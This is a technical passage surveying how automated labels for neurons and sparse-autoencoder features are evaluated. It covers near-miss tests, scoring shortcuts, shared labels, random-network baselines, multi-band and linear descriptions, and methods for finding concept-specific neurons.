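Some patterns carried over between the novels and the Wikipedia passages. The team tracked how often particular words appeared as a neuron's activation increased. In 5.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common in both corpora or steadily rarer in both. If the two corpora were unrelated, the figure would be about 3%.

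A mixed corpus is a partial remedy. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and found that each set of top texts came from at least two of them. But the paper acknowledges that a neuron's highest activations could still all come from one kind of text. It is safer to rank the texts in each corpus separately and see whether the same label fits.

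BERT's sentence vectors are an unusual case, and SAE features that activate on single tokens may depend less on the corpus, but their scores still depend on similar choices. For SAEs on two language models, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the corpus, the random draw of activating texts, the labelling model and the wording of the label. These choices affected the scores more than the type of SAE did.

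### An audit of high-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues checked whether a high simulation score guarantees a good label. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neuron labels that scored at least 0.8 and tested each in two ways. First, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one into a sentence, then recorded whether the neuron activated. Second, they searched a large corpus for phrases that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those fit the label.

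On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the phrases that fit its label (P(active | concept) = 0.64), and 50% of the phrases that activated it fit the label (P(concept | active) = 0.50). For example, a neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" activated on "1959" but not on "2003", and also activated in a sentence about revamping a website.

The mean F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons, so the labels contained information about their neurons. But the simulation score did not predict which labels were best. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1, though the range of scores in this group was too narrow for a strong correlation to be likely.

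Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active, so a faint response to an unrelated word counted as much as a strong one. This may have made the labels look worse than they are. A higher threshold might have raised P(concept | active), but it could only have lowered P(active | concept).

### A label that passes against random texts and fails against near misses

To illustrate the problem with top-and-random sampling, Huang and colleagues invent a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that five random texts will include one that does, so a simulation test will rarely show that the label is wrong.

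Detection has the same weakness. Suppose a test contains 50 activating texts and 20 inactive ones, and the scoring model applies every label correctly. The table shows the balanced accuracy of three labels when the inactive texts are random and when they all mention 2001. The third label, "the 2000 Olympics", fits 10 of the 50 activating texts.

| Label | Random texts | Texts with "2001" |
|---|---:|---:|
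| the years 2000 and 2001 | 1 | 0.5 |
| the year 2000 | 1 | 1 |
| the 2000 Olympics | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first two labels tie when the inactive texts are random. With near misses instead, the scoring model wrongly accepts all 20 inactive texts for the first label, which gives ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, no better than accepting every text. The near misses don't change the score of the Olympics label. That label is too narrow, and it loses points only because the activating texts are varied enough to include other mentions of 2000.

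A score against near misses does not estimate how often a label is wrong in ordinary text, because that depends on how common the near misses are. If "2000" appears twice as often as "2001", the first label is correct for about two-thirds of the texts it covers.

### Finding near-miss texts

Huang and colleagues used the simplest way to find near misses, which is to start from the label and collect texts that fit it but do not activate the unit. This works best when a language model writes varied texts. EleutherAI warns that a model asked for examples of "stop" might always write "don't stop", so its examples would miss the contexts that refute the label.

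Another way to test a description is to start from the activating texts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generates texts similar to those that activate a feature and checks whether they activate it too. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for inactive sentences that closely resemble activating ones. They argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to leave out the possibility that a feature has several meanings.

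Their method also revises the label by breaking it into components, which can describe different meanings, and improving it step by step while exploring several versions as branches of a tree. Ma and colleagues report that both the component format and the tree search produced better labels, and that their closer negatives exposed biases in existing labelling methods. *NeuronScope*, which the next section covers, also splits a neuron's meanings before labelling them.

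Near misses are especially useful for abstract labels. A feature that activates during step-by-step reasoning may respond only to words that often accompany such reasoning, such as "therefore". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) test this in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* by inserting such words into texts that contain no reasoning. They also use a language model to search for counterexamples: texts without reasoning that activate the feature, and texts with reasoning that do not.

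In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent does the whole task, proposing several labels for a feature and designing tests for them. A person would work in a similar way, since a text is most informative when two plausible labels lead to opposite predictions about it.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 138 studies and graded the evidence for a feature's label. It rates a few selected activating examples as weak evidence, correct predictions on unseen texts as moderate, and success against hard negatives and similar features as stronger. The paired-image test that Gu and colleagues published in November 2026 meets the last standard for image features, because the model treats the two images in each pair as similar.

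Near misses can refute a label only if it is clear what the label covers. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the GPT-2 XL labels. If a neuron labelled "mentions of pizza and related food items" does not activate on "lasagne", the label may be wrong, or lasagne may not count as related. Before running the test, it helps to write down a few texts that the label covers and a few that it does not.

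### Passing the test without reading the label

The way software builds test items can also reveal the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) studied fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features and their labels. For 500 features of GPT-2 small, the scoring models averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that counted the marked tokens and ignored both the label and the text reached 0.969.

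The rule works because the software chooses marks differently for the two kinds of items. In an activating passage, it marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In an inactive passage, the number of tokens it marks is the average number with any activation in an activating passage, rounded up. Inactive passages therefore have more marks on average (3.6) than activating ones (1.9).

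Applying the rule requires knowing how many marks the inactive passages have. Chen also tested a version that infers this from the largest number of marks in the test. On 500 new features, this version scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the scoring models. On a small set of tests for Gemma 2 2B, it was unclear which did better.

In OpenAI's 2023 data, the order of the texts is also a clue to the activations, because each file lists the five most activating texts first. In a sample of 400 neurons, predictions based only on this order had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, higher than the 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

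A score of 0.84 is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the label can get 0.97. This does not show that the scoring models used the clues in the marks, and the Llama model's score stayed about the same when Chen removed them. Chen also did not find that published rankings of features were wrong.

Shuffling the labels among features is a better comparison. Chen cut passages at random points to remove the clue from token position and had a model called Jev predict the activations. The average correlation was 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, which is good evidence that the labels were informative. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score a rule can get without the label.

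A high score may also reflect how well a label suits the scoring model. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, labels by human experts scored 58%, an AI agent's labels scored 82%, and Delphi's scored 84%. The researchers suggest that the quality of the features may limit how well any method can do. But as EleutherAI had noted, people do not necessarily write labels that help a language model pass detection and fuzzing tests, so the experts' lower score does not show that they understood the features less well.

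### One label for many features

An accurate label may not identify a feature, because other features can share it. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) measured how often this happens in 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Experts had labelled the features by hand, and McCann counted two labels as the same only if their text was identical.

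There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The most common, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features. To measure how much a label reveals, McCann calculated the uncertainty that remains once it is known. If $n_a$ of the $N$ features have label $a$, this is

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a = 2.85 \text{ bits},$$

compared with $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits without the label. Knowing the label is like narrowing the choice from 722 features to about seven.

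These figures don't apply to SAEs in general. The features came from many layers of two models, and most of the common labels concern grammar, so repeated labels such as "plural nouns" across layers are unsurprising. But counting only identical labels misses near-duplicates such as "plural nouns" and "plural NPs". Duplicate labels within a single layer are more troubling. In one layer, ten features had the label "she".

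Exclusive labels are easy to misread. A feature that responds only to plural nouns may not be the only feature that responds to them, so switching it off may leave dozens of others active.

Some shared labels are too broad. The experts noted that certain "plural nouns" features activate in algebra or scientific contexts. Ordinary sentences with plural nouns would be near misses for these features and would show that the label needs more detail. But if two features activate on exactly the same texts, no description of their inputs can distinguish them, and only their effects on the model's output might.

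McCann proposes a discrimination score to measure how well a label separates a feature from similar ones. For a feature $f$ and a similar feature $g$, a language model receives the label of $f$ and two texts, one that activates only $f$ and one that activates only $g$. It then picks the text more likely to activate $f$. The score is the share of correct choices, so a label that fits both features equally well gets about 0.5. With eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, this takes 32 comparisons per label.

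McCann did not test the score on real labels. EleutherAI had tried texts from similar features in 2024 but put the results in an appendix because its method did not fully account for features that activate together. Using texts that activate only one of the two features avoids that problem.

McCann's alternative, which needs less computation, divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share it. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would drop to about 0.009. This seems too harsh, since a correct label would lose most of its score just because the dataset contains many similar features.

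### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar. The gap was wider in small models, and an earlier study of one-layer networks had found a clear difference. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the model could not recognise repeated words. Scores in this control were close to chance, which suggests that the scoring model was not relying on clues such as the number of marks, since the control probably contained them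 too.

The labels that scored highly for random models could still be correct. A network with random weights gives the same word a similar vector each time, so an SAE can find features for particular words, and a label that names the word is correct. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models tended to activate on one or a few tokens. Features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers only in trained models. The score does not measure whether training produced the feature.

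*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar problem when the language model was trained but parts of the SAE were random. Such SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

Other measures separate trained and random models better. *SAEBench* repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B, and the automated score was again only slightly higher for the trained model. But simple classifiers that used the model's activations to detect known concepts were 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% accurate for the random one.

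*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in small groups of a model's own dimensions, without an SAE. None of the 175 features tested passed the cutoff in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in a random version of Mistral 7B. These results support Heap and colleagues' advice to also run every measure on a random copy of the network.

A simpler way to check an individual feature is to remove the context. EleutherAI took tokens that activated a feature, put each one among 19 random tokens and recorded how often the feature still activated. If a feature nearly always still activates, its label should include only the word, with no description of the context. A substantial share of the features in GPT-2's early layers behaved this way.

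## Describing weaker activations and several meanings

Testing a label on near misses can show that it is wrong, but a label that passes may still describe only part of what a neuron does. If a neuron responds strongly to snow and more weakly to dogs, the label "snow" is correct but incomplete. How much the omission matters depends on how strongly the weaker activations affect the network's output.

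In one image classifier, inputs outside a neuron's top 10% accounted on average for more than two-thirds of its effect. Longer descriptions can cover more of this activity, though some methods for writing them start from only the strongest activations.

### How much of a neuron's effect comes from weaker activations

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), Oikarinen and Weng removed each neuron of ResNet-50 in turn by setting its activation to zero. The neurons were channels, which they ranked by their average over the image. For every photo in ImageNet's validation set, they recorded the change in accuracy and in loss, a measure of error that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. A neuron's impact on image $x$ is

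$$I(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{change in accuracy on } x}{\text{total accuracy}} - \frac{\text{change in loss on } x}{\text{total loss}}\right),$$

where each change is the value with the neuron minus the value without it, and the totals add up all images. A positive impact means that the neuron helps. Top Impact is the share of the total that comes from the fraction $\beta$ of images with the highest activations:

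$$\text{TI}(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } \beta} |I(x)|}{\sum_{x} |I(x)|}.$$

| Images included | First layer | Last group of layers | All neurons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top 0.03% (15 images, as in MILAN) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images, as in CLIP-Dissect) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

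An image in the top 0.2% of activations has about 7.6 times the impact of an average image. But these images are so few that a label based on them alone leaves out over 98% of the neuron's effect.

Two features of the measure may exaggerate the role of weak activations. It adds up absolute values, so small random changes in the loss count as impact even if they cancel out over many images. Setting a neuron to zero also removes any constant part of its activation. A neuron with an activation of 3 on dogs and 1 on all other images would have an impact everywhere, although only its response to dogs distinguishes images. Setting the neuron to its mean activation instead of zero would reduce this problem. The results also come from a single image classifier, and language models may differ.

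### Logical combinations of concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection from single concepts to formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They built the formulas with beam search, which keeps only a few candidates at each step:

1. Calculate the IoU of every single concept with the neuron's active regions, and keep the ten best.
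2. Combine each of these with further concepts using AND, OR and NOT.
3. Calculate the IoU of the new formulas and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" labels neurons with logical formulas that combine several concepts, and tests this on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. Network Dissection labelled one neuron in that layer "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raised the IoU to 0.17. The formula included baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds but excluded football fields, so the label "bullring" was far too narrow.

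Across all neurons, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase is inevitable because a longer formula gives the search more ways to fit the same regions. Beam search can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses this with an exact search.

A neuron whose formula contains an OR may still have a single meaning. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Of the other 88 neurons, 28 had formulas whose words seemed unrelated even though the images shared something visible. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a neuron that detected vertical rails, which the dataset had no word for. A person has to look at the images to tell such a neuron from a polysemantic one.

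For these image neurons, Mu and Andreas counted only the top 0.5% of activations as active, as Network Dissection does. Their formulas therefore describe strong activations in more detail but leave out weak ones. In a second experiment, on a language model that judged whether one sentence contradicts another, they counted every activation above zero. This threshold includes weak activations but treats them the same as strong ones. One neuron in this model activated when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not the second, and it pushed the model towards answering "contradiction".

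### A separate description for each band of activation

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) kept the formulas but wrote one for each level of activation. Their method collects a neuron's non-zero activations over the whole dataset and divides them into five bands with K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby values. For each band, it treats the regions within that band as active and everything else as inactive, then searches for the three-concept formula with the highest IoU.

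Five searches per neuron would be slow, so the method first uses the sizes and positions of each formula's concepts to estimate the highest IoU the formula could reach. It then calculates the exact IoU only for promising formulas. In a test on the strongest activations, this cut the number of exact calculations from about 39,700 to 129 per neuron, and the time from over an hour to under two minutes.

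To see which labels were meaningful, La Rosa and colleagues also ran the method on untrained networks. Every band there received labels such as "black OR blue OR grey", which fit almost any photo. They called these default labels and counted how often they appeared in a trained ResNet-18:

| Band of activation | Mean IoU | Share with default labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
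| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The weakest band has the highest IoU and the least informative labels. Its activations are spread over most of every image, so they overlap well with any label that covers a similar area. IoU is therefore unsuitable for comparing bands. An untrained network is a useful check here, as it is for SAE labels.

Bands 3 and 4 lie below the strongest activations but almost never have default labels. In some neurons, they show a broader version of the same concept. For example, one neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. In other neurons, the meaning changes completely, as in one that responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different bands.

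When La Rosa and colleagues considered all five bands, they judged about 85% of 128 neurons polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found among the strongest activations. They warn that this judgement is subjective. The 85% figure may also be too high if they counted the colour labels of the weakest band as separate meanings.

### A weighted sum of concepts

Bands require fixed boundaries, but a neuron's response may change gradually. Linear Explanations, the method that Oikarinen and Weng propose, instead predicts the activation itself as a sum of concepts with weights:

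$$\text{predicted activation}(x) = w_1\,c_1(x) + w_2\,c_2(x) + \dots$$

Here $c_1(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ shows the first concept, and $w_1$ is how much that concept adds to the activation. The method has three steps.

Each row of the concept matrix is the concept vector of one candidate label. The values come from the dataset's annotations or from SigLIP scores adjusted to behave like probabilities. With SigLIP, the matrix contained about 8,400 concepts.

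**Sparse regression.** The method looks for the weights that best predict the activations on 70% of the images. It minimises

$$\sum_x \big(\text{activation}(x) - \text{predicted activation}(x)\big)^2 + \lambda \times \text{size of the weights}.$$

The second term makes most weights zero, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly. This still leaves too many concepts for a readable description.

The method builds the description by greedy search, starting with no concepts. At each step, it tries the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and adds the one that raises the correlation most. It recalculates the weights each time and measures the correlation on another 10% of the images. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if no addition raises the correlation by at least 0.02. It calculates the final score on the last 20% of the images.

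Suppose the result is "3 × snow + 1 × dog". For three new images, it predicts:

| Image | Snow | Dog | Predicted activation | Real activation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ski slope | 1.0 | 0 | 3 × 1.0 + 1 × 0 = 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Dog on a beach | 0 | 0.9 | 3 × 0 + 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Empty street | 0.1 | 0 | 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0 = 0.3 | 0.2 |

The label "snow" alone would wrongly rank the dog below the street, but its correlation with the real activations is still 0.93, compared with 0.997 for the weighted sum. The ski slope accounts for most of the variation, so missing the weaker meaning lowers the correlation only slightly. A good simulation score therefore does not rule out a second meaning at lower activations.

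The example resembles a real ResNet-50 neuron, which responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The older methods found only snow and skiing. Another neuron responded to birds at all activation levels, but the kind of bird differed between levels.

A weighted sum can be wrong because it assumes that the effects of concepts add up. It predicts 4 for a dog in the snow even if the neuron's actual activation is different. If a neuron responds only to cats in cartons, the sum will wrongly predict some activation for a cat or a carton alone, whereas a formula with AND can describe the neuron exactly. The greedy search also favours concepts with high positive weights, so it may miss concepts that lower the activation.

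Oikarinen and Weng compared simulation scores for neurons near the output of five networks:

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Linear Explanations, dataset labels | Linear Explanations, SigLIP | Concepts per neuron, SigLIP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 4.68 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 4.25 |
| VGG-16 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 6.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.82 |
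| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 1.51 |

The simulator was another SigLIP model, which gave the SigLIP version an advantage. With a CLIP simulator, that version's score for ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30, still above CLIP-Dissect's 0.17.

Much of the improvement probably comes from choosing labels that fit all the images instead of only the top 100. Length does not seem to be the main reason, because fewer than two concepts per neuron were enough to at least double CLIP-Dissect's score for the two vision transformers (ViT) in the last two rows.

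### Splitting a description into separate meanings

For language models, one can group the activating texts by meaning and write a label for each group. Kopf and colleagues did this in 2025 with the texts that most activated a neuron. *NeuronScope* (January 2026) does something slightly different, because it groups parts of a draft description instead of the texts themselves:

1. GPT-4o reads texts that strongly activate the neuron and drafts several descriptions.
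2. It splits the drafts into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #".
3. An embedding model turns each condition into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones. The condition nearest the centre of each group becomes its label.
4. GPT-4o proposes eight revised versions of each label, a simulator scores them, and the best one is kept for the next round. There are up to five rounds.

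The number of meanings varied by model, with an average of 4.5 to 5.5 labels per neuron in four layers of Llama 3.1 8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The revision step raised the simulation score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested.

Both versions had the same split, so that comparison shows that feedback improves the labels but not whether splitting them helps. The labels can also overlap. For one Llama neuron, three of the six final labels concerned the symbol # or the start of a comment in code, so the six labels did not describe six separate meanings. A draft had also mentioned words such as "calculate" and "compute", but none of the final labels did.

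*NeuronScope* also drafts its descriptions from high-activation texts, so it cannot find a meaning that appears only at lower activations. Adding texts from each activation band before the first step would be a simple way to look for such a meaning.

### Activation ranges in language models

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) asked how several concepts share one neuron. They ran texts from labelled datasets, such as news stories sorted by topic, through BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B, and plotted each neuron's activations separately for each topic. The activations for a topic usually formed a bell curve, and the means differed between topics.

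Their "neurons" are components of the vector that one layer passes to the next, whereas most labelling studies examine neurons inside a layer. Such components can be harder to label. In the last block of ViT-B/16, Linear Explanations scored 0.15 for these components and 0.35 for ordinary neurons.

The overlap between the curves varied greatly, although the abstract describes it as minimal. For BERT on a dataset with 14 types of encyclopaedia article, 86% of the comparisons between two concepts had an overlap below 25%. For Llama on a dataset of emotions, only 4% did, and 42% had an overlap above 75%. An activation in the shared part of two curves could have come from either concept.

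To act on one concept, Haider and colleagues calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a neuron's activations on texts with that concept. They then set the neuron to zero only when its activation lies between

$$\mu - 2.5\sigma \quad \text{and} \quad \mu + 2.5\sigma.$$

If the activations for the concept follow a bell curve, this range contains about 99% of them. The intervention should therefore remove the concept almost as well as switching the neuron off completely. Any advantage over switching it off comes from the other concepts' activations that fall outside the range.

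The range for one concept contains fewer of another concept's activations when their curves are farther apart. If the two concepts have the same standard deviation and their means are one standard deviation apart, the range for the first contains 93% of the second's activations, so the intervention leaves only 7% of them unchanged. If the means are three standard deviations apart, the range contains 31%.

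The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on the target topic and on the other topics. The intervention affected 50% of the neurons in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama.

| Model and dataset | Whole neuron: target | Whole neuron: others | Range only: target | Range only: others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopaedia | 81.0 | 15.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
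| Llama, news | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopaedia | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

Acting on the range clearly did less damage to other topics than acting on the whole neuron, but Llama still lost about half to two-thirds of its accuracy on them. The range was also not better on every measure. For GPT-2 on news, confidence in the correct answer for other topics fell by 22 points with the range and 16 with the whole neuron.

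The benefit for ordinary text was larger. Llama's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 7.0 before any intervention. Removing a news topic raised it to an average of 12.8 with whole neurons and 8.0 with ranges. Part of this gain is unsurprising, since an intervention that applies less often changes the model less.

### Are weak activations noise?

One reason to ignore weak activations is that they may carry no meaning. The default labels support this for the weakest band in ReLU networks, but not for the middle bands. How often a band has default labels depends on its distance from zero rather than its position in the ranking. In a DenseNet-161 layer without ReLU, where activations can be negative, band 3 contains the values near zero and had default labels 95% of the time, compared with 5% for each of the lowest and highest bands.

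The ablation results show that weaker activations change the output, but not that they have a meaning people can name. Oikarinen and Weng tested this more directly by replacing a neuron's activations with those predicted from its description. A score of 1 means the network's loss stays the same on every image, and 0 means the prediction works no better than the neuron's mean activation. Linear Explanations scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02, so even the better descriptions miss most of what the neuron contributes.

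They suspect that much of the remainder has no simple description, and suggest applying their method to SAE features instead. If a neuron's weaker activations come from many concepts that share it, an SAE may separate those concepts better than a longer label can. This is a good reason to prefer SAE features for finding out which concepts a layer represents. But someone who plans to delete or edit a particular neuron still needs to know everything that activates it, even weakly.

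SAE features may also need more than one label. Haider and colleagues repeated their intervention on features from two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Setting whole features to zero raised perplexity by 9.5 and 6.2. Acting only on ranges of activation raised it by 1.0 and 0.3, and also caused smaller losses on other topics. They conclude that the features still mix related concepts. However, a feature could instead have one meaning and respond to it more strongly in some texts than in others, which would also make acting on a range less harmful than removing the whole feature.

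The evidence justifies checking the middle of the activation range before calling a label complete. It justifies a separate label for activations close to zero only if the same label does not appear in an untrained network.

### What longer descriptions cost

A description in five bands with three concepts each contains 15 concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT. Oikarinen and Weng object that this is hard to understand, and their own descriptions use fewer than five concepts for a typical ResNet-50 neuron. They also cite a 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, which found that people often understand a neuron's strongest activations but soon struggle when weaker ones are included.

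Each extra concept also improves the score less than the one before. For ResNet-50, descriptions with exactly four concepts scored 0.355 and those with five scored 0.377. That gain of 0.022 may justify a fifth concept when the goal is to predict activations, but a person who has to scan hundreds of labels would probably prefer the shorter description.

The methods differ more in computing time than in the length of their descriptions. Linear Explanations takes half an hour to prepare the concept matrix once, then about four seconds per neuron. *NeuronScope* may score 40 revised versions of each label, which makes 200 for a neuron with five meanings.

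Longer descriptions are also harder to check, because a correct part can hide a wrong one. In "snow OR dog OR lamp", the first two concepts might account for the whole score. Removing one concept at a time and scoring the rest on new images shows which concepts contribute. Stating the activation level for each part, as in "snow and skiing at high activations, dog-like animals at lower ones", also helps readers know where to look for examples of each.

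## Finding the neurons that respond to a given concept in a language model

Researchers often start with a concept, such as French or a personality trait, and look for the neurons that respond to it, instead of starting with a neuron and looking for its label. They collect texts with and without the concept, score every neuron by how well its activation separates the two groups, and keep the neurons with the highest scores.

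A neuron's response to a concept can be scored by the difference between its mean activations on texts with and without the concept, its average precision as a classifier for the concept, or the entropy of its activation rates across several categories. All three scores depend on which texts without the concept are used for comparison, and a search through hundreds of thousands of neurons will produce some good scores by chance.

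### The difference of mean activations

If $\mu_j^{+}$ is neuron $j$'s mean activation on inputs with the concept and $\mu_j^{-}$ its mean on inputs without it, the score is

$$\text{score}_j = \left|\mu_j^{+} - \mu_j^{-}\right|.$$

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) introduced this ranking as "Probeless". Most earlier methods trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations, and ranked neurons by their importance to it. Probeless only requires averaging activations and sorting neurons. For an attribute with more than two values, such as grammatical case, it adds up the differences in average activation between every pair of values.

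The rankings were fairly consistent across languages. In one 768-neuron layer of multilingual BERT, the top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and the top 100 in French shared 70 neurons. Two random selections of 100 would share about 13.

The absolute value also gives a high rank to neurons that become less active when the concept appears. Some later versions omit it and find only neurons that become more active.

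The score also favours neurons with large activations. Suppose half of the texts show the concept. One neuron averages 12 on those texts and 10 on the rest, with an overall standard deviation of 8. A second neuron averages 1.0 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first has the larger difference (2 against 0.9), but its correlation with the concept is 0.125, against 0.9 for the second. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation is therefore safer when comparing neurons.

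### Average precision and "expert" neurons

Average precision avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the activations. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, treat each neuron as a classifier for the concept:

1. Run the model on sentences with and without the concept.
2. Take the neuron's highest activation in each sentence.
3. Rank the sentences by this number and calculate the average precision.
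4. Call the neuron an expert if its average precision exceeds a chosen threshold.

One study tested 1,641 concepts, most of them particular meanings of a word, each with 100 to 1,000 positive sentences and 100 to 1,000 negative ones. GPT-2 Large had 414,720 units to search, and RoBERTa-Large had 221,184. In RoBERTa-Large, almost every concept whose negative sentences lacked the word had a unit with an average precision above 0.90. The median concept had seven units above 0.95.

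Taking a neuron's highest activation in each sentence makes the score sensitive to sentence length. A neuron that activates at random on 1% of tokens will activate in about 18% of 20-token sentences and 45% of 60-token sentences. If the positive sentences are longer, this neuron will seem to respond to the concept. The average precision expected by chance equals the share of positive texts, so a score of 0.6 is weak if half of the texts are positive but much better if only a tenth are.

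### The entropy of activation rates

Languages are a set of categories, and a neuron may respond to one, several or all of them. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measure this with language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each language $k$, they calculate the neuron's activation rate $p_k$, the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero. This is P(active | concept) with the language as the concept. They then divide the rates by their sum and calculate the entropy of the result:

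$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_m p_m}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k.$$

Low entropy means that one or two languages account for most of the neuron's activity. For rates of 0.30, 0.01 and 0.01 in three languages, the sum is 0.32, so the shares are 0.9375, 0.03125 and 0.03125. The entropy is

$$-0.9375\ln 0.9375 - 2 \times 0.03125 \ln 0.03125 \approx 0.28 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Equal rates would give $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

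Dividing each activation rate by the sum of the rates discards the neuron's overall level of activity. Rates of 0.003, 0.0001 and 0.0001 also give an entropy of 0.28, although this neuron is inactive on 99.7% of tokens in its preferred language. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as the reason for requiring a minimum activation rate.

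Tang and colleagues set the minimum at the 95th percentile of all activation rates, which was 0.515 for LLaMA-2 70B. This is strict enough to rule out the neuron with a rate of 0.30, however exclusive it is. They select the neurons with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of the total. A fixed percentage always produces a list, so the length of the list doesn't show how many neurons are truly specific to a language.

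The rule works for other categories too. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied it to programming languages, with minimum rates of 0.531 in CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Why the highest mean activation is a poor guide

Another, perhaps simpler, rule is to choose the neuron with the highest mean activation on French text. The table compares this rule with the others for three invented neurons and equal amounts of French, English and Chinese text. Whenever they are active, the first neuron has an activation of 5 and the other two have an activation of 2. Each token counts as one input.

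| Measure | Always-on neuron | French neuron | Rare French neuron |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Activation rate in French | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| Activation rate in each other language | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Mean activation on French | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| Difference of means | 0 | 0.58 | 0.006 |
| Average precision (chance is 0.33) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| LAPE, in nats | 1.10 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

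Ranking by mean activation puts the always-on neuron first, although that neuron does not distinguish French from other text. Ranking by difference of means or by average precision puts the French neuron first. LAPE cannot separate the French neuron from the rarely active one without a minimum activation rate, and a minimum of 0.515 would exclude both.

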